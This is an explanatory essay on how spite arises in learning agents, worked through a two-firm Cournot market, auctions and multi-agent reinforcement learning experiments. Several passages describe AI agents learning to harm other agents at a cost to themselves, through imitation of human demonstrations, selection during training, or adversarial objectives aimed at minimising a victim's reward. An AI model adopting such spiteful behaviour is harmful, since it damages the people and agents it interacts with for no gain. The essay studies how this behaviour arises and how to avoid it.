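# Spite in learning agents: how it arises from imitation, learning and selection, and how it differs from spite written into an objective

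## What counts as spite in a learning agent

Spite, in evolutionary biology and game theory, is behaviour that harms both its target and the individual who does it. Theft and predation also harm others, but the thief and the predator gain from them. Because a spiteful individual ends up worse off, it is hard to see why natural selection, or learning from reward, would ever produce one. Accounts differ on how common spite is, and the answer depends a good deal on what one counts as spite. *Stochastic ultimatum game* (2026) refers to spite in organisms from microbes to humans, while *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* describes it as rare in animals and surprisingly common in people.

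The same puzzle arises for learning agents, meaning anything whose behaviour changes with experience, such as a firm that copies its competitors, a program that learns a game by trial and error, or a language model trained on human writing. Without being designed to, such an agent might come to harm others even when this leaves it worse off. To ask how this could happen, we need a definition of spite that works for an agent with no offspring.

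The usual starting point is the biologist W. D. Hamilton's classification of social behaviour by its effect on the actor and on the recipient. He named selfishness and altruism in 1964 and spite in 1970. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) proposed the term "mutual benefit" in *Social semantics* for behaviour that helps both sides, because biologists also used "cooperation" and "mutualism" for other things.

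| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

A single organism can act both altruistically and spitefully. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases iron-scavenging molecules that benefit its neighbours and toxins that harm them. If producing each substance reduces the bacterium's own reproduction, as Krupp assumes in *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)*, then releasing the iron-scavengers is altruistic and releasing the toxins is spiteful.

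Biologists fill in the table with fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring. For a learning agent, two quantities could be used instead. Its *payoff* is what it materially gets from an interaction, such as profit or points. Its *fitness* is the quantity that determines whether agents or strategies survive, spread or disappear, such as the tournament score a developer uses to decide which program to keep. The agent's *objective*, meaning what it tries to bring about, may differ from both.

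### A market with two firms

A small market makes these differences easy to compute. In the model that economists name after Antoine Augustin Cournot, firms choose how much to produce, and the total determines the price. Take two firms selling the same good, and let the profit on each unit be 12 minus the total output of both. A firm producing *q* against a rival producing *r* then earns

profit = *q* × (12 − *q* − *r*).

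Producing more means selling more units, but it also thins the margin on every unit in the market, the rival's included. Against a rival that produces 4, the possibilities look like this:

| Own output | Profit per unit | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 8 |

The firm does best by producing 4 itself. The two firms are identical, so the same holds for the rival. Both producing 4 is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Economists call it the Cournot outcome. Each firm earns 16. If each produced 3, both would earn 18, but either one could then earn 20 by raising its output to 4, so the arrangement would not hold without some further threat or agreement.

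The *competitive* or *Walrasian* outcome in the same market occurs when price equals marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Profit per unit is then zero, which happens at a total output of 12, or 6 per firm. Firms reach this outcome if they ignore their own effect on the price and keep expanding output as long as another unit is profitable. Producing 6 each is not a Nash equilibrium for firms that account for that effect, because either could cut its output to 3 while the other stays at 6 and earn 9 instead of nothing.

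Suppose both firms are at 4 and one moves to 5. Its own profit falls from 16 to 15 and the rival's falls from 16 to 12, so the move is spiteful compared with staying at 4. If the rival stays at 4, other one-unit moves fall into the other three boxes of Hamilton's table. Going from 4 to 3 costs the mover 1 and gives the rival 4, which is altruism. Going from 3 to 4 gains the mover 1 and costs the rival 4, which is selfishness. Going from 5 to 4 raises both firms' profits, which is mutual benefit.

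The rival loses more than the mover for any increase in output smaller than 4, because raising output by *x* from the Cournot outcome lowers the mover's profit by *x*² and the rival's by 4*x*. Vallee and Yildizoglu (2007), in *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning*, derive the same pattern for small increases in markets with any number of identical firms and much more general demand and cost functions.

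### What the verdict depends on

Whether producing 5 is spiteful depends on what else the firm could have done. It is spiteful compared with producing 4. Compared with 6, it leaves the mover 3 better off and the rival 4 better off, so a firm that had planned to produce 6 and settled for 5 has helped both. If the alternative was 3, the mover earns 15 either way, but producing 5 takes 8 from the rival.

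That last comparison is a boundary case, and usage varies. *Spite* (Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2001) allows for a "weak" form in which the actor loses nothing. *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness* (Kimbrough and Reiss, 2012) gave people repeated, unobserved chances to harm anonymous others at no cost, and called it spite when they did. Most participants either avoided the harm or imposed as much as they could. This is informative about people, but harm that leaves the actor no worse off does not pose the original puzzle. An agent that cares only about its own profit has no reason to prefer 3 to 5, and it may pick 5 by a coin toss. Picking 5 over 4 does need explaining, so the natural benchmark is the action that would have earned the agent most.

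West and colleagues' version of the table counts consequences over a whole lifetime, which rules out several well-known cases of apparent spite in animals. Foster and colleagues recount Hamilton's discussion of *Toxorhynchites* mosquito larvae, which kill other larvae nearby before pupating and leave them uneaten. The killing protects the larva once it becomes a helpless pupa, which its neighbours would otherwise have eaten.

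In the market example, whether an act is spiteful also depends on how many rounds are counted. If the rival responds to an output of 5 with its most profitable output, it cuts back to 3.5, and the mover's profit rises to 17.5. Over two rounds the mover earns 32.5, compared with 32 if it had not changed its output, so the act that was spiteful over one round is selfish over two. Biologists can stop counting an act's effects when the organism dies, but a computer program has no equally obvious endpoint. The count could cover a single round, a training run or a whole period of use.

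Whether an act counts as spite also depends on whether its effects are measured in payoff or fitness. Suppose the two firms are programs and a developer has two places to fill in the next generation. If their profits are equal, each program keeps its place; otherwise copies of the higher earner take both. When both produce 4 units, each leaves one copy. If one moves to 5, it earns 15 against its rival's 12, so it leaves two copies and the rival leaves none. The move is spiteful when measured in payoff but selfish when measured in fitness, because the program that makes it gains a copy.

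*Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) describes a less extreme case. A firm that forgoes some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but if it hurts its profit-maximising competitors more, it is still more likely to survive than they are. Schaffer's firm harms itself by West and colleagues' standard, which is based on absolute fitness, but the program in the developer's tournament does not, because the number of places is fixed and its number of copies therefore depends entirely on its rank.

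Biologists have argued over the same accounting. Some had called animals spiteful for holding larger territories than they need, because these animals sacrifice offspring to shut others out. Patel, West and Biernaskie reworked the model in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* and found that the actor's remaining offspring face less competition for space. When this benefit to the actor is counted, the behaviour is selfish. The benefit is greatest in small populations, and a market of two firms is the smallest possible population of competitors.

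Payoff is a more useful measure than fitness for defining spite in learning agents. An observer can measure payoff in each interaction, and it leaves open why the behaviour persisted, whereas a definition based on fitness would already answer that question. A *spiteful act* is one that lowers both the actor's payoff and another's, compared with an alternative the actor had. *Selfish harm* lowers another's payoff but raises the actor's.

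An act is also spiteful only with respect to a particular pair. Krupp points out that in a population of fixed size every gain to one individual is a loss to others, so an act can't be classified until one specifies whose gains and losses to compare. When a firm goes from 4 to 5, the move is spiteful between the two firms, which together lose 5, but it benefits their customers, who gain 8.5 by the standard measure of consumer surplus.

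### Look-alikes

The severity of a harmful act is a poor guide to whether it is spiteful. Male bower birds wreck the display structures of other males, and Hamilton read this as selfishness, since it reduces the reproductive success of competitors. Foster and colleagues list about a dozen other behaviours that biologists had called spiteful but that probably benefit the actor, such as gulls killing their neighbours' chicks and monkeys harassing mating couples.

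Costly punishment is harder to distinguish from spite because the payoffs are the same in the round when it happens. Under the definition in *Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019), the victim of a cheat takes a temporary loss to harm the cheat, who then behaves more cooperatively, so the punisher recovers the loss. Male cleaner fish, for example, punish female partners that cheat a client fish the two are serving together.

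Much human punishment may fail this test. Raihani and Bshary cite two-player experiments in which cheats became more cooperative if their partner had cooperated. Once the analysis accounted for this, punishment had no additional effect. They suggest that people often punish to end up as well off as the target, or better off, regardless of what the target does next. So when an agent hurts a wrongdoer at a loss to itself, an observer should call it deterrence only after seeing the agent benefit later.

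Envy is a motive that may never lead to an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* describes an "envious preference" for neither party having some good over only the rival having it. Someone may envy a neighbour's new car and still leave it alone. Envy also depends on being behind. With both firms at 4, neither has anything to envy, but once one moves to 5, the other earns 12 against its rival's 15. If the second firm also moves to 5 out of envy, both earn 10. This act is spiteful because the firm gives up 2 of its own earnings to reduce its rival's by 5.

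Finally, a firm may do harm by mistake. Suppose it expects the rival to produce 2, so it produces 5, which would be its most profitable output in that case, but the rival produces 4. Judged by payoffs alone, this is as spiteful as doing so deliberately. Unlike a deliberately spiteful firm, however, a firm that cares about its own profit will go back to 4 once it learns of its error.

### Acts, objectives and learning rules

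A spiteful act can be identified from the payoffs alone, without knowing what went on inside the agent. A *spiteful objective* gives negative weight to another agent's payoff for its own sake. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton describe this as a terminal preference for frustrating others' preferences. An agent can have a spiteful objective without acting spitefully. If firms produce only whole units, a firm that raises its output from 4 to 5 lowers its own profit by a quarter as much as it lowers its rival's. A firm with a spiteful objective that would give up at most a tenth of what its rival loses therefore stays at 4.

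A *learning rule* can also produce spiteful acts when no agent aims at harm. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) studies a rule called "imitate-the-best". In a two-player game, an agent following it adopts the opponent's last action if the opponent earned strictly more in the previous round, and otherwise repeats its own. Suppose the other firm slips from 4 to 5 and earns 15 while the imitator earns 12. The imitator then copies the 5 in the next round. This is the same move the envious firm makes, at the same cost to itself and to the other firm, but the imitator needs no preference about the other's profit to make it.

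"Imitation" has a second meaning in machine learning. Imitate-the-best is *imitation of success*, in which the agent compares earnings and copies whoever did better. In *imitation of examples*, developers train an agent to reproduce demonstrated behaviour, whatever that behaviour earned. A model trained this way on the records of a firm that always produced 5 will produce 5 too, even if the firm went bankrupt doing it. An imitator of success would have switched as soon as some other output earned more.

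### Ways of getting from 4 to 5

The most direct way to make an agent spiteful is to write harm to others into its objective. Any firm willing to give up more than a quarter of a unit for each unit its rival loses will go from 4 to 5 on purpose.

An agent that copies success can reach 5 by copying a rival's mistake, as above, and may go beyond it. Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang (2025), in *Evolving Rules*, contrast two standard results for markets in which every firm follows the same fixed rule. Firms that imitate the top earner and occasionally make mistakes end up at the competitive outcome in the long run, whereas firms that each choose the best reply to the others' last outputs settle at the Cournot outcome. Vriend (2000), in *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, attributes the gap between learning from oneself and learning from others to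 a *spite effect*, in which a deviation lowers the deviator's profit but lowers the others' profits more, so the deviator earns more than they do and is the one to copy. An agent that looks only at its own profits has no such reason to leave 4, although what it learns depends on how its rival reacts.

Which agents meet can matter as much as how they learn. Hamilton explained spite by arguing that evolution can favor harming individuals who are less related to the actor than average, and *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* studies agents that choose their partners as they go. Selection during training may also produce spite. According to Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, the standard model of selection on payoffs rules spite out, and they propose a version in which selection acts on local outcomes instead. A developer who keeps the winner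 of each two-firm match is selecting in roughly that way, because a firm that earns 5 is kept over a rival that earns 4.

An agent could also learn the habit from people. Macé and colleagues give the example of a system that learns from the demonstrations of someone who often retaliates even when it brings them no benefit. If a manager in the records answers every slight with a price war, a model that faithfully imitates the manager will start price wars too.

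## Spite written into an agent's objective

The simplest spiteful objective is the agent's own payoff minus a fixed multiple of the other agent's:

objective = own payoff − α × other's payoff.

The multiplier α is the *spite coefficient*, which is how many units of its own payoff the agent would give up to reduce the other's payoff by one unit. An agent with α = 0 cares only about its own payoff, and an agent with a negative α is altruistic.

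In the two-firm market, a firm producing *q* against a rival producing *r* earns 12 − *q* − *r* on each unit, and so does the rival. The firm's objective is therefore

(*q* − α*r*) × (12 − *q* − *r*).

Suppose the firm produces slightly more. It earns 12 − *q* − *r* per unit on the extra output. But the extra output also thins the margin on everything both firms sell, which costs the firm *q* and the rival *r* for each unit added. The rival's loss is worth α*r* to the firm. The firm has reached its best output when the gain equals the net cost, 12 − *q* − *r* = *q* − α*r*, or

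*q* = (12 − (1 − α)*r*) / 2.

If the rival produces 4, the firm's best output is 4 + 2α. Any positive α pushes the firm above the Cournot output, because a small enough increase reduces its own profit by almost nothing compared with what the rival loses. The threshold of a quarter applies only to firms that have to change output by whole units.

If both firms have the same α, they produce the same amount, so setting *r* equal to *q* gives each an output of 12/(3 − α).

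| α | Output per firm | Profit per unit | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 4.36 | 3.27 | 14.28 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 |
| 0.75 | 5.33 | 1.33 | 7.11 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

At α = 0.5, either firm could raise its profit from 11.52 to 12.96 by cutting its output to 3.6. It doesn't, because the rival's profit would rise to 17.28, and the firm's objective would fall from 5.76 to 4.32.

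### What happens at α = 1

An agent with α = 1 maximises the difference between its payoff and the other's. If both firms do this, their objectives always add up to zero, so the game is *zero-sum* in those objectives. One firm's objective can rise only if the other's falls, even though their profits can still rise or fall together.

The difference in profits is *q*(12 − *q*) − *r*(12 − *r*). The firm controls only the first term, which is largest at *q* = 6, so 6 is its best output whatever the rival does. When both firms produce 6, they earn nothing, which is the competitive outcome. Firms that copy the top earner also end up there, because copying also depends on who earned more, but they don't have to want the rival to lose.

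Two such firms have nothing to gain from a deal. If they agreed to produce 3 each, both would earn 18, but the difference between their profits would still be zero. At α = 0.5, the same deal would raise each firm's objective from 5.76 to 9. Above α = 1, a firm would rather both earn nothing than both earn 18.

A spiteful firm may earn more than it would without the spite. Suppose one firm has α = 1 and the other cares only about its own profit. The first produces 6, the second does best by cutting back to 3, and they earn 18 and 9. Given that the rival produces 3, choosing 6 is spiteful, because producing 4.5 would have earned the firm 20.25 and the rival 13.5. But the spiteful firm's 18 is more than the 16 that each of two selfish firms would earn, because its rival responds to the spite by producing less.

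### More than two firms

Suppose each of *n* firms subtracts α times the *average* profit of its rivals from its own profit. The same steps give an output of 12/(*n* + 1 − α) per firm. Five selfish firms produce 2 each, for a total of 10, and five firms with α = 1 produce 2.4 each, for a total of 12. At α = 1 the total is 12, the competitive level, for any number of firms. Spite makes less difference when there are many firms, because selfish firms then already produce close to 12 in total.

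Subtracting the *sum* of the rivals' profits has a much stronger effect. Output per firm becomes 12/(*n* + 1 − α(*n* − 1)), so three firms with α = 1 produce 6 units each and lose 6 on every unit. Each accepts its own loss because the other two together lose twice as much. A designer who reuses a value of α from a two-agent game in a larger one has to check which version the formula uses.

### Objectives without a fixed α

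Contests often reward agents for winning, whatever the margin. *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* (Sharma and Sandholm, 2010) mentions the Trading Agents Competition, where an agent might care more about its ranking than its absolute performance. Suppose the firm with the higher profit gets a reward of 1, the other gets −1, and a tie gives both 0. A firm that produces 6 never earns less than its rival, so both firms producing 6 is again an equilibrium.

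A firm with the win-or-lose reward, unlike one with α = 1, would give up no profit to win by more, though it would give up any amount to turn a defeat into a win. Against a rival that produces 4, a firm with α = 1 produces 6. A firm that only wants to win would be just as satisfied with 5, which earns it 15 against the rival's 12, or with 7, which earns it 7 against 4.

Economists who study fairness often use an objective that depends on who is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, assume that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them at least as much when they are behind as when they are ahead. For two players, the objective is

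own payoff − *e* × max(other − own, 0) − *g* × max(own − other, 0).

Only one of the two penalties applies at a time. The weight *e* is for being behind, which resembles envy, and *g* is for being ahead, which resembles guilt. (Fehr and Schmidt call these weights α and β; the letters here avoid a clash with the spite coefficient.)

For a player who is behind, the formula rearranges to (1 + *e*) × own − *e* × other, which amounts to a spite coefficient of *e*/(1 + *e*), always below 1. Fehr and Schmidt think at least some people have an *e* as high as 4. Such a person would give up a dollar to take 1.25 dollars from someone who is ahead of them. Once ahead, the same player puts a positive weight on the other's payoff.

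The envy term therefore produces a spiteful act only when the agent is behind and can take more than (1 + *e*)/*e* from the other for each unit it gives up. An envious firm will match its rival's move from 4 to 5, giving up 2 to take 5 from the rival, only if *e* is above 2/3. Neither firm will then go back to 4 alone, because it would gain 2 but fall 3 behind. A single mistake can therefore lead two envious firms to move to 5 and stay there, whereas firms with a fixed α above a quarter would leave 4 without any mistake.

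Fehr and Schmidt leave out people who enjoy being ahead (those with a negative *g*). They believe such people exist but find that including them would have almost no effect on the equilibria of the experiments they consider. An agent with a fixed positive α is of this kind, since it keeps harming the other player even when it is ahead.

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, has the weight depend on what the other player is like. A player's weight on the other's payoff is

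(*a* + λ*b*) / (1 + λ),

where *a* is the player's own disposition and *b* is the other's, as far as the player can judge it. Both lie between −1 for spite and 1 for altruism. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the other's disposition matters. With λ = 0, the weight is fixed, as in the simple objective with α = −*a*.

Levine fitted this formula to data from the ultimatum game, in which one player demands part of $10 and the other can accept, or reject and leave both with nothing. Rejecting a demand for $7 means giving up $3 to deny the other player $7, and people rejected demands of about $7 or more 35% of the time.

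A fixed weight can explain these rejections but not the demands. To fit the data, the middle group of players must be indifferent between accepting and rejecting a $7 demand, which implies a weight of −3/7. But players that spiteful would do better demanding $7 than $6, and most of them demanded about $6. When λ is above zero, a large demand suggests that the person making it is spiteful, so even a mildly spiteful responder may reject it.

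In the version Levine settled on, λ is 0.45, and 20% of players have a disposition of −0.9, 52% have −0.22 and 28% have 0.29. A player from the middle group puts a weight of −0.22 on another member of that group, −0.43 on a spiteful player and −0.06 on an altruistic one. Even the altruists put a slightly negative weight on the spiteful. Levine based these figures on 130 demands sorted into three sizes, and other values fit about as well. But the figures also carried over to a different game, in which players take turns to grab a growing pot of money or pass. Players' choices in that game fell short of the model's best choices by about 1.5 cents a game, compared with 14.5 cents when Levine assumed that everyone was selfish.

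An agent with a spiteful objective may also behave no differently from a selfish one. Levine considers an experiment in which nine buyers bid for an object worth $10 to each of them. If one buyer bids low, the object still sells, and the seller and the winning buyer still share $10. A losing buyer can't reduce that total, so a spiteful buyer has the same reasons to bid as a selfish one. The price rose to about $10, as it would with selfish buyers. In the Cournot market, by contrast, each firm's output directly lowers what the other earns.

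### Spiteful bidding

Researchers have worked out the fixed-α objective most fully for auctions. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A selfish bidder should bid exactly what the item is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Bidding more would change the result only when the highest rival bid fell between the item's worth and the bidder's own bid, and then the bidder would win at a loss.

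A spiteful bidder also cares what the winner pays, and a losing bid can set that price. In Sharma and Sandholm's example, two bidders with α = 0.1 value an item at 5 and 10. If both bid truthfully, the second bidder wins, pays 5 and gains 5, which the loser counts as −0.5. If the loser had bid 8, the winner would have gained only 2, which the loser would count as −0.2.

The overbid costs nothing in this example because the winner's value really is 10. A bidder who overbids without knowing the rival's value might win by accident. Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, calculate the best bid given this risk for a bidder with α = 1 whose rival bids truthfully, when each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum. The best bid is halfway between the bidder's own value and the maximum.

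If the maximum is $24, a bidder who values the item at $10 should bid $17. Averaged over all possible values, bidding this way instead of truthfully lowers the bidder's expected gain from $4 to $3 and the rival's from $4 to $1. A small overbid costs the bidder almost nothing, for the same reason that a small increase in output above 4 does. Bidding *x* too much costs the bidder at most *x*, and only if the rival's bid falls between the bidder's value and the bidder's bid, but whenever the rival bids higher still, the rival pays *x* more.

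When both bidders have α = 1, each has to allow for the other's overbidding, which makes accidental wins more expensive. Under Morgan and colleagues' formula, the bidder who values the item at $10 now bids about $14.67. A bidder who values it at nothing bids $8, while a bidder with the highest possible value bids exactly that value, because no rival can value the item more.

Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2007), in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, find that these second-price bids don't depend on the number of bidders. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, spite moves bids closer to true values. With two bidders and the same spread of values, selfish bidders offer half of what the item is worth to them, and bidders with α = 1 offer two thirds. They also find that the seller's expected revenue is the same under both rules when bidders are selfish, but higher in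 the second-price auction when bidders are even slightly spiteful. The revenues are equal again only when bidders are completely malicious, meaning they don't care about their own profit.

In equilibrium, bidders act as if they differed in spite more than they do. Sharma and Sandholm show that when one bidder has α = 0.7 and the other α = 0.3, each bids by the formula for equally spiteful bidders, but with α = 1.63 in place of 0.7 and α = 0.13 in place of 0.3. The less spiteful bidder bids less aggressively and the more spiteful one bids more aggressively, much as the selfish firm cut its output to 3 when its rival produced 6.

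People overbid in laboratory auctions. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* reports an experiment broadly consistent with a model in which bidders overbid when they know that a rival values the item more. But overbidding alone is weak evidence of spite. Morgan and colleagues prove that in first-price auctions, spiteful bidders and risk-averse bidders can follow exactly the same bidding rule. Risk aversion doesn't explain bids above one's own value in second-price auctions, however, because a selfish bidder there should bid truthfully whatever its attitude to risk.

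### Putting the term into learning agents

In *reinforcement learning*, a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. A designer can add a term to this reward that depends on other agents' payoffs.

Researchers mostly use plainly spiteful objectives to attack or stress-test other agents. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recounts that earlier work on non-zero-sum games rewarded the attacker with its own gain minus the victim's reward, which corresponds to α = 1. Other attackers are rewarded only for minimising the victim's reward, which corresponds to an infinite α.

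*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) explains why the unlimited version prepares an agent poorly for cooperation. In its example, the attacker picks an action that gives the victim a reward of −1 whatever the victim does, so the victim can't learn anything from the encounter. When training leads an agent to act against its own interest in the underlying game, the paper calls this "self-sabotage".

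Envy has also been used to improve cooperation. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) gave Fehr and Schmidt's objective to agents in simple video games. Because rewards arrive at different times in these games, the agents compared running totals in which rewards counted for less as they aged. Every agent could see everyone's total.

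One game directly tested whether the envy term makes agents harm others for no material gain. Two players collected apples in separate rooms, and one room started with twice as many apples as the other. The player in the poorer room could press a button that destroyed all the apples the other had not yet collected. Selfish agents never pressed it, and envious agents did. The player lost no apples by pressing the button, so this is the boundary case of harm without gain, not a clear sacrifice.

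### When spite helps the group

Hughes and colleagues' main experiments let agents harm others at a loss to themselves. Groups of five played Harvest, in which each apple gives a reward of 1 and apples grow back faster where more of them remain. If the agents pick every apple in a patch, none grow back there. Any agent could fire a beam that subtracted 1 from its own reward and 50 from the reward of the agent it hit. The strongest results came with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05, each of which the formula divides by four, the number of other agents. With these weights, an agent that trails one other by only two apples and is ahead of the rest does better by its own objective if it hits the agent in front.

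A single envious agent among the five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. It fined agents that took too much, and they learned to hold back. The group collected more in total than five selfish agents did, even though the fines destroyed a great deal of reward. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the envy signal. Overpicking brings reward immediately and does its damage later, so agents learn restraint sooner from a prompt fine than they would from the shortage.

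Fehr and Schmidt describe a similar pattern in people, who tend to stop contributing to a common fund when others free-ride but keep contributing when they can pay to punish free riders. In their model, a few inequity-averse players can be enough to make a selfish majority contribute.

The fines help because they fall mostly on agents that take too much. With a fixed α, the fines would be less well targeted. An agent that put a weight of more than 0.02 on each of the others' losses would gain from every hit it could land, whether on a restrained agent or a greedy one, so agents could not protect themselves by taking less. In the Cournot market, a firm can harm the others only by producing more. This benefits customers but adds to the overproduction that already keeps the firms from earning 18 each.

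Envy also failed in Hughes and colleagues' other main game, Cleanup, where apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. A fine can discourage an agent from picking apples, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive. Guilt, a dislike of being ahead, worked better. In groups where all five agents had it, two regularly cleaned, and the group avoided the losses from fines. But selfish agents can exploit guilty ones, and guilt worked only when most of the group had it.

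Later researchers have often chosen social rewards that give agents less reason to attack. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) gives each agent a target split of reward between itself and others. Targets can be spiteful, but the experiments cover only those from selfish to altruistic. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), agents mainly dislike having a worse reputation than their peers. They can catch up in reputation by contributing more, whereas an agent behind in payoff can also close the gap by hurting someone.

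Inequity aversion is still used, for example as a baseline for a newer method in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026). But Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fairness over Equality* that it can backfire when agents start from unequal positions. They use a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and gets five extra years whatever happens. If both cooperate, the prisoner with the conviction serves 6 years and the other serves 1. If the prisoner with the conviction defects, that prisoner serves 5 years and the other serves 3.

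Defecting saves the second prisoner one year and shrinks the gap from five years to two. An envy weight of *e* therefore raises the temptation to defect from 1 to 1 + 3*e*, even though the first prisoner only cooperated. Between equal prisoners, envy would add nothing to that temptation. Similarly, a firm with much higher costs than its rival would nearly always be behind, so its envy would work much like a fixed spite coefficient. To remedy this, Demir and colleagues measure each agent's reward against its own range of possible rewards before comparing it with anyone else's.

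Most of these designs assume that agents can see one another's rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) drops this assumption. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, then watches another agent and estimates what it would have earned in that agent's place. In one version, an agent that believes it is behind gives negative weight to whatever seems to go well for the agent ahead, so it can learn to harm others without seeing their rewards.

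In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents that relied on such estimates produced more than those that saw the true rewards, and their worst-off agent received more than twice as much. In Commons Harvest, which depends on restraint, agents that saw the true rewards produced the most, but almost all of the extra went to a single agent.

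## How copying the most successful agent produces spite

Firms that copy whichever firm earned the most can drive each other's profits to zero, even if they care nothing about each other. Two firms with a spite coefficient of 1 produce the same result on purpose.

Suppose both firms in the two-firm market follow imitate-the-best, copying the output of whichever firm earned more in the last round, but occasionally try a random output instead. Neither knows how profit depends on output.

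| Event | Outputs | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| First firm tries 5 | 5 and 4 | 15 and 12 |
| Second firm copies the 5 | 5 and 5 | 10 and 10 |
| First firm tries 6 | 6 and 5 | 6 and 5 |
| Second firm copies the 6 | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

All four moves are spiteful, because each lowers both firms' profits. They reduce the mover's profit by 1, 2, 4 and 5 in turn, and the other firm's by 4, 5, 5 and 6. But neither firm intends harm. The first is experimenting, and the second is trying to earn more. Copying doesn't raise the second firm's profit, because the first firm earned 15 by producing 5 while the second produced 4. Once the second firm also produces 5, neither firm faces a rival that produces 4.

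The slide ends at 6. If one firm then tries 5, it earns 5 and the other earns 6. The experiment has paid off, since the firm was earning nothing before, but it is behind, so it copies its rival and goes back to 6. That return is spiteful too, because it costs the firm 5 and the rival 6. If a firm tries 7 instead, every unit sells at a loss of 1, so it loses 7 while the other loses 6, and again it goes back. (This assumes that units cost something to make, so that the price can fall below cost. If they were free to make, the price would stop at zero and the firms would tie.)

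The spite effect works here because both firms sell at the same margin. The gap between their profits is the gap between their outputs times that margin, or

(*q* − *r*) × (12 − *q* − *r*).

When the margin is positive, the larger firm earns more, and when it is negative, the smaller firm loses less. If both firms have been producing the same amount and one tries a new output, the other copies it exactly when the new output is closer to 6 than the old one. A firm that moved from 4 to 7 would therefore be copied, and each firm would then lose 14. From 7, only an output between 5 and 7 would be copied.

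The same rule breaks up collusion. If both firms produce 3 and earn 18, a firm that switches to 4 earns 20 while its rival earns 15, and the rival copies it. This step is selfish, because the firm that moves gains 2. Moving from 4 to 5 is spiteful, but imitators treat the two steps alike because they never compare a firm's profit with what it earned before.

### Schaffer's test of stability

Biologists call a strategy *evolutionarily stable* if, once everyone has adopted it, a newcomer with a different strategy can't do better than the rest. The original definition assumes an infinite population, in which a single newcomer makes no difference to anyone else's average payoff. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended it to finite populations. When all members of the population compete with one another at once, a strategy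 *s* passes his test if, for every alternative *t*,

payoff to *s* when one of the others plays *t* ≥ payoff to *t* when all the others play *s*.

Both payoffs come from the same round, after the newcomer has arrived. The test for a Nash equilibrium compares the newcomer's payoff with what it would have earned by staying with *s*.

Schaffer's condition amounts to maximising relative payoff. Rearranged, the condition is that the newcomer's lead over the others is never above zero. A newcomer that plays *s* has a lead of zero, so *s* is stable when no strategy gives a bigger lead than *s* does, given that everyone else plays *s*. *The Evolutionary Logic of Feeling Small* (Alós-Ferrer and Ania, 2002) describes a stable strategy as a symmetric Nash equilibrium of the game in which players care about relative payoffs.

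In the two-firm market, a newcomer producing *q* against a firm producing the Cournot output of 4 earns (*q* − 4)(8 − *q*) more than that firm. This difference is positive for any *q* between 4 and 8, so the Cournot output fails the test. Against a firm producing 6, the difference is −(*q* − 6)², which is never positive, so 6 passes. A firm with α = 1 would also choose 6.

Unlike the spite that Hamilton explained, this kind doesn't depend on who the victims are. A firm that raises its output lowers the price for every competitor.

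### Vega-Redondo's theorem

A strategy can be stable even if agents never find it, but Vega-Redondo proved in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (1997) that imitators in a Cournot market find the competitive output and produce it nearly all the time.

His market can have any fixed number of firms, all selling the same good and facing the same costs. The price falls as total output rises. Each firm chooses its output from a finite list that includes the competitive output, and it sees every firm's output and profit. Each round, a firm usually copies an output that earned the highest profit in the previous round, but with a small probability it picks at random from the whole list. As that probability shrinks towards zero, the share of rounds in which all firms produce the competitive output approaches 100%.

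The proof depends on one inequality. If some firms produce the competitive output *w* and all the others produce some other amount *q*, the firms producing *w* earn strictly more.

By definition, no output is more profitable than *w* at the price that would hold if every firm produced *w*. If *q* is smaller than *w*, total output is lower and the actual price is higher, which favours the firms at *w* because they sell more. If *q* is larger, the actual price is lower, which again favours the firms at *w* because they sell less.

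The rest of the proof depends on how many firms must experiment for the market to reach *w* or leave it. Without experiments, copying soon leads all firms to the same output. If that output isn't *w*, a single firm that happens to try *w* will earn more than the others, and they will copy it. But a single firm that leaves *w* earns less than the others and returns, so at least two firms must experiment in the same round for the market to move away. If each firm experiments once in a hundred rounds, two given firms do so together only once in ten thousand. As experiments become rarer, leaving *w* therefore becomes less likely relative to reaching it.

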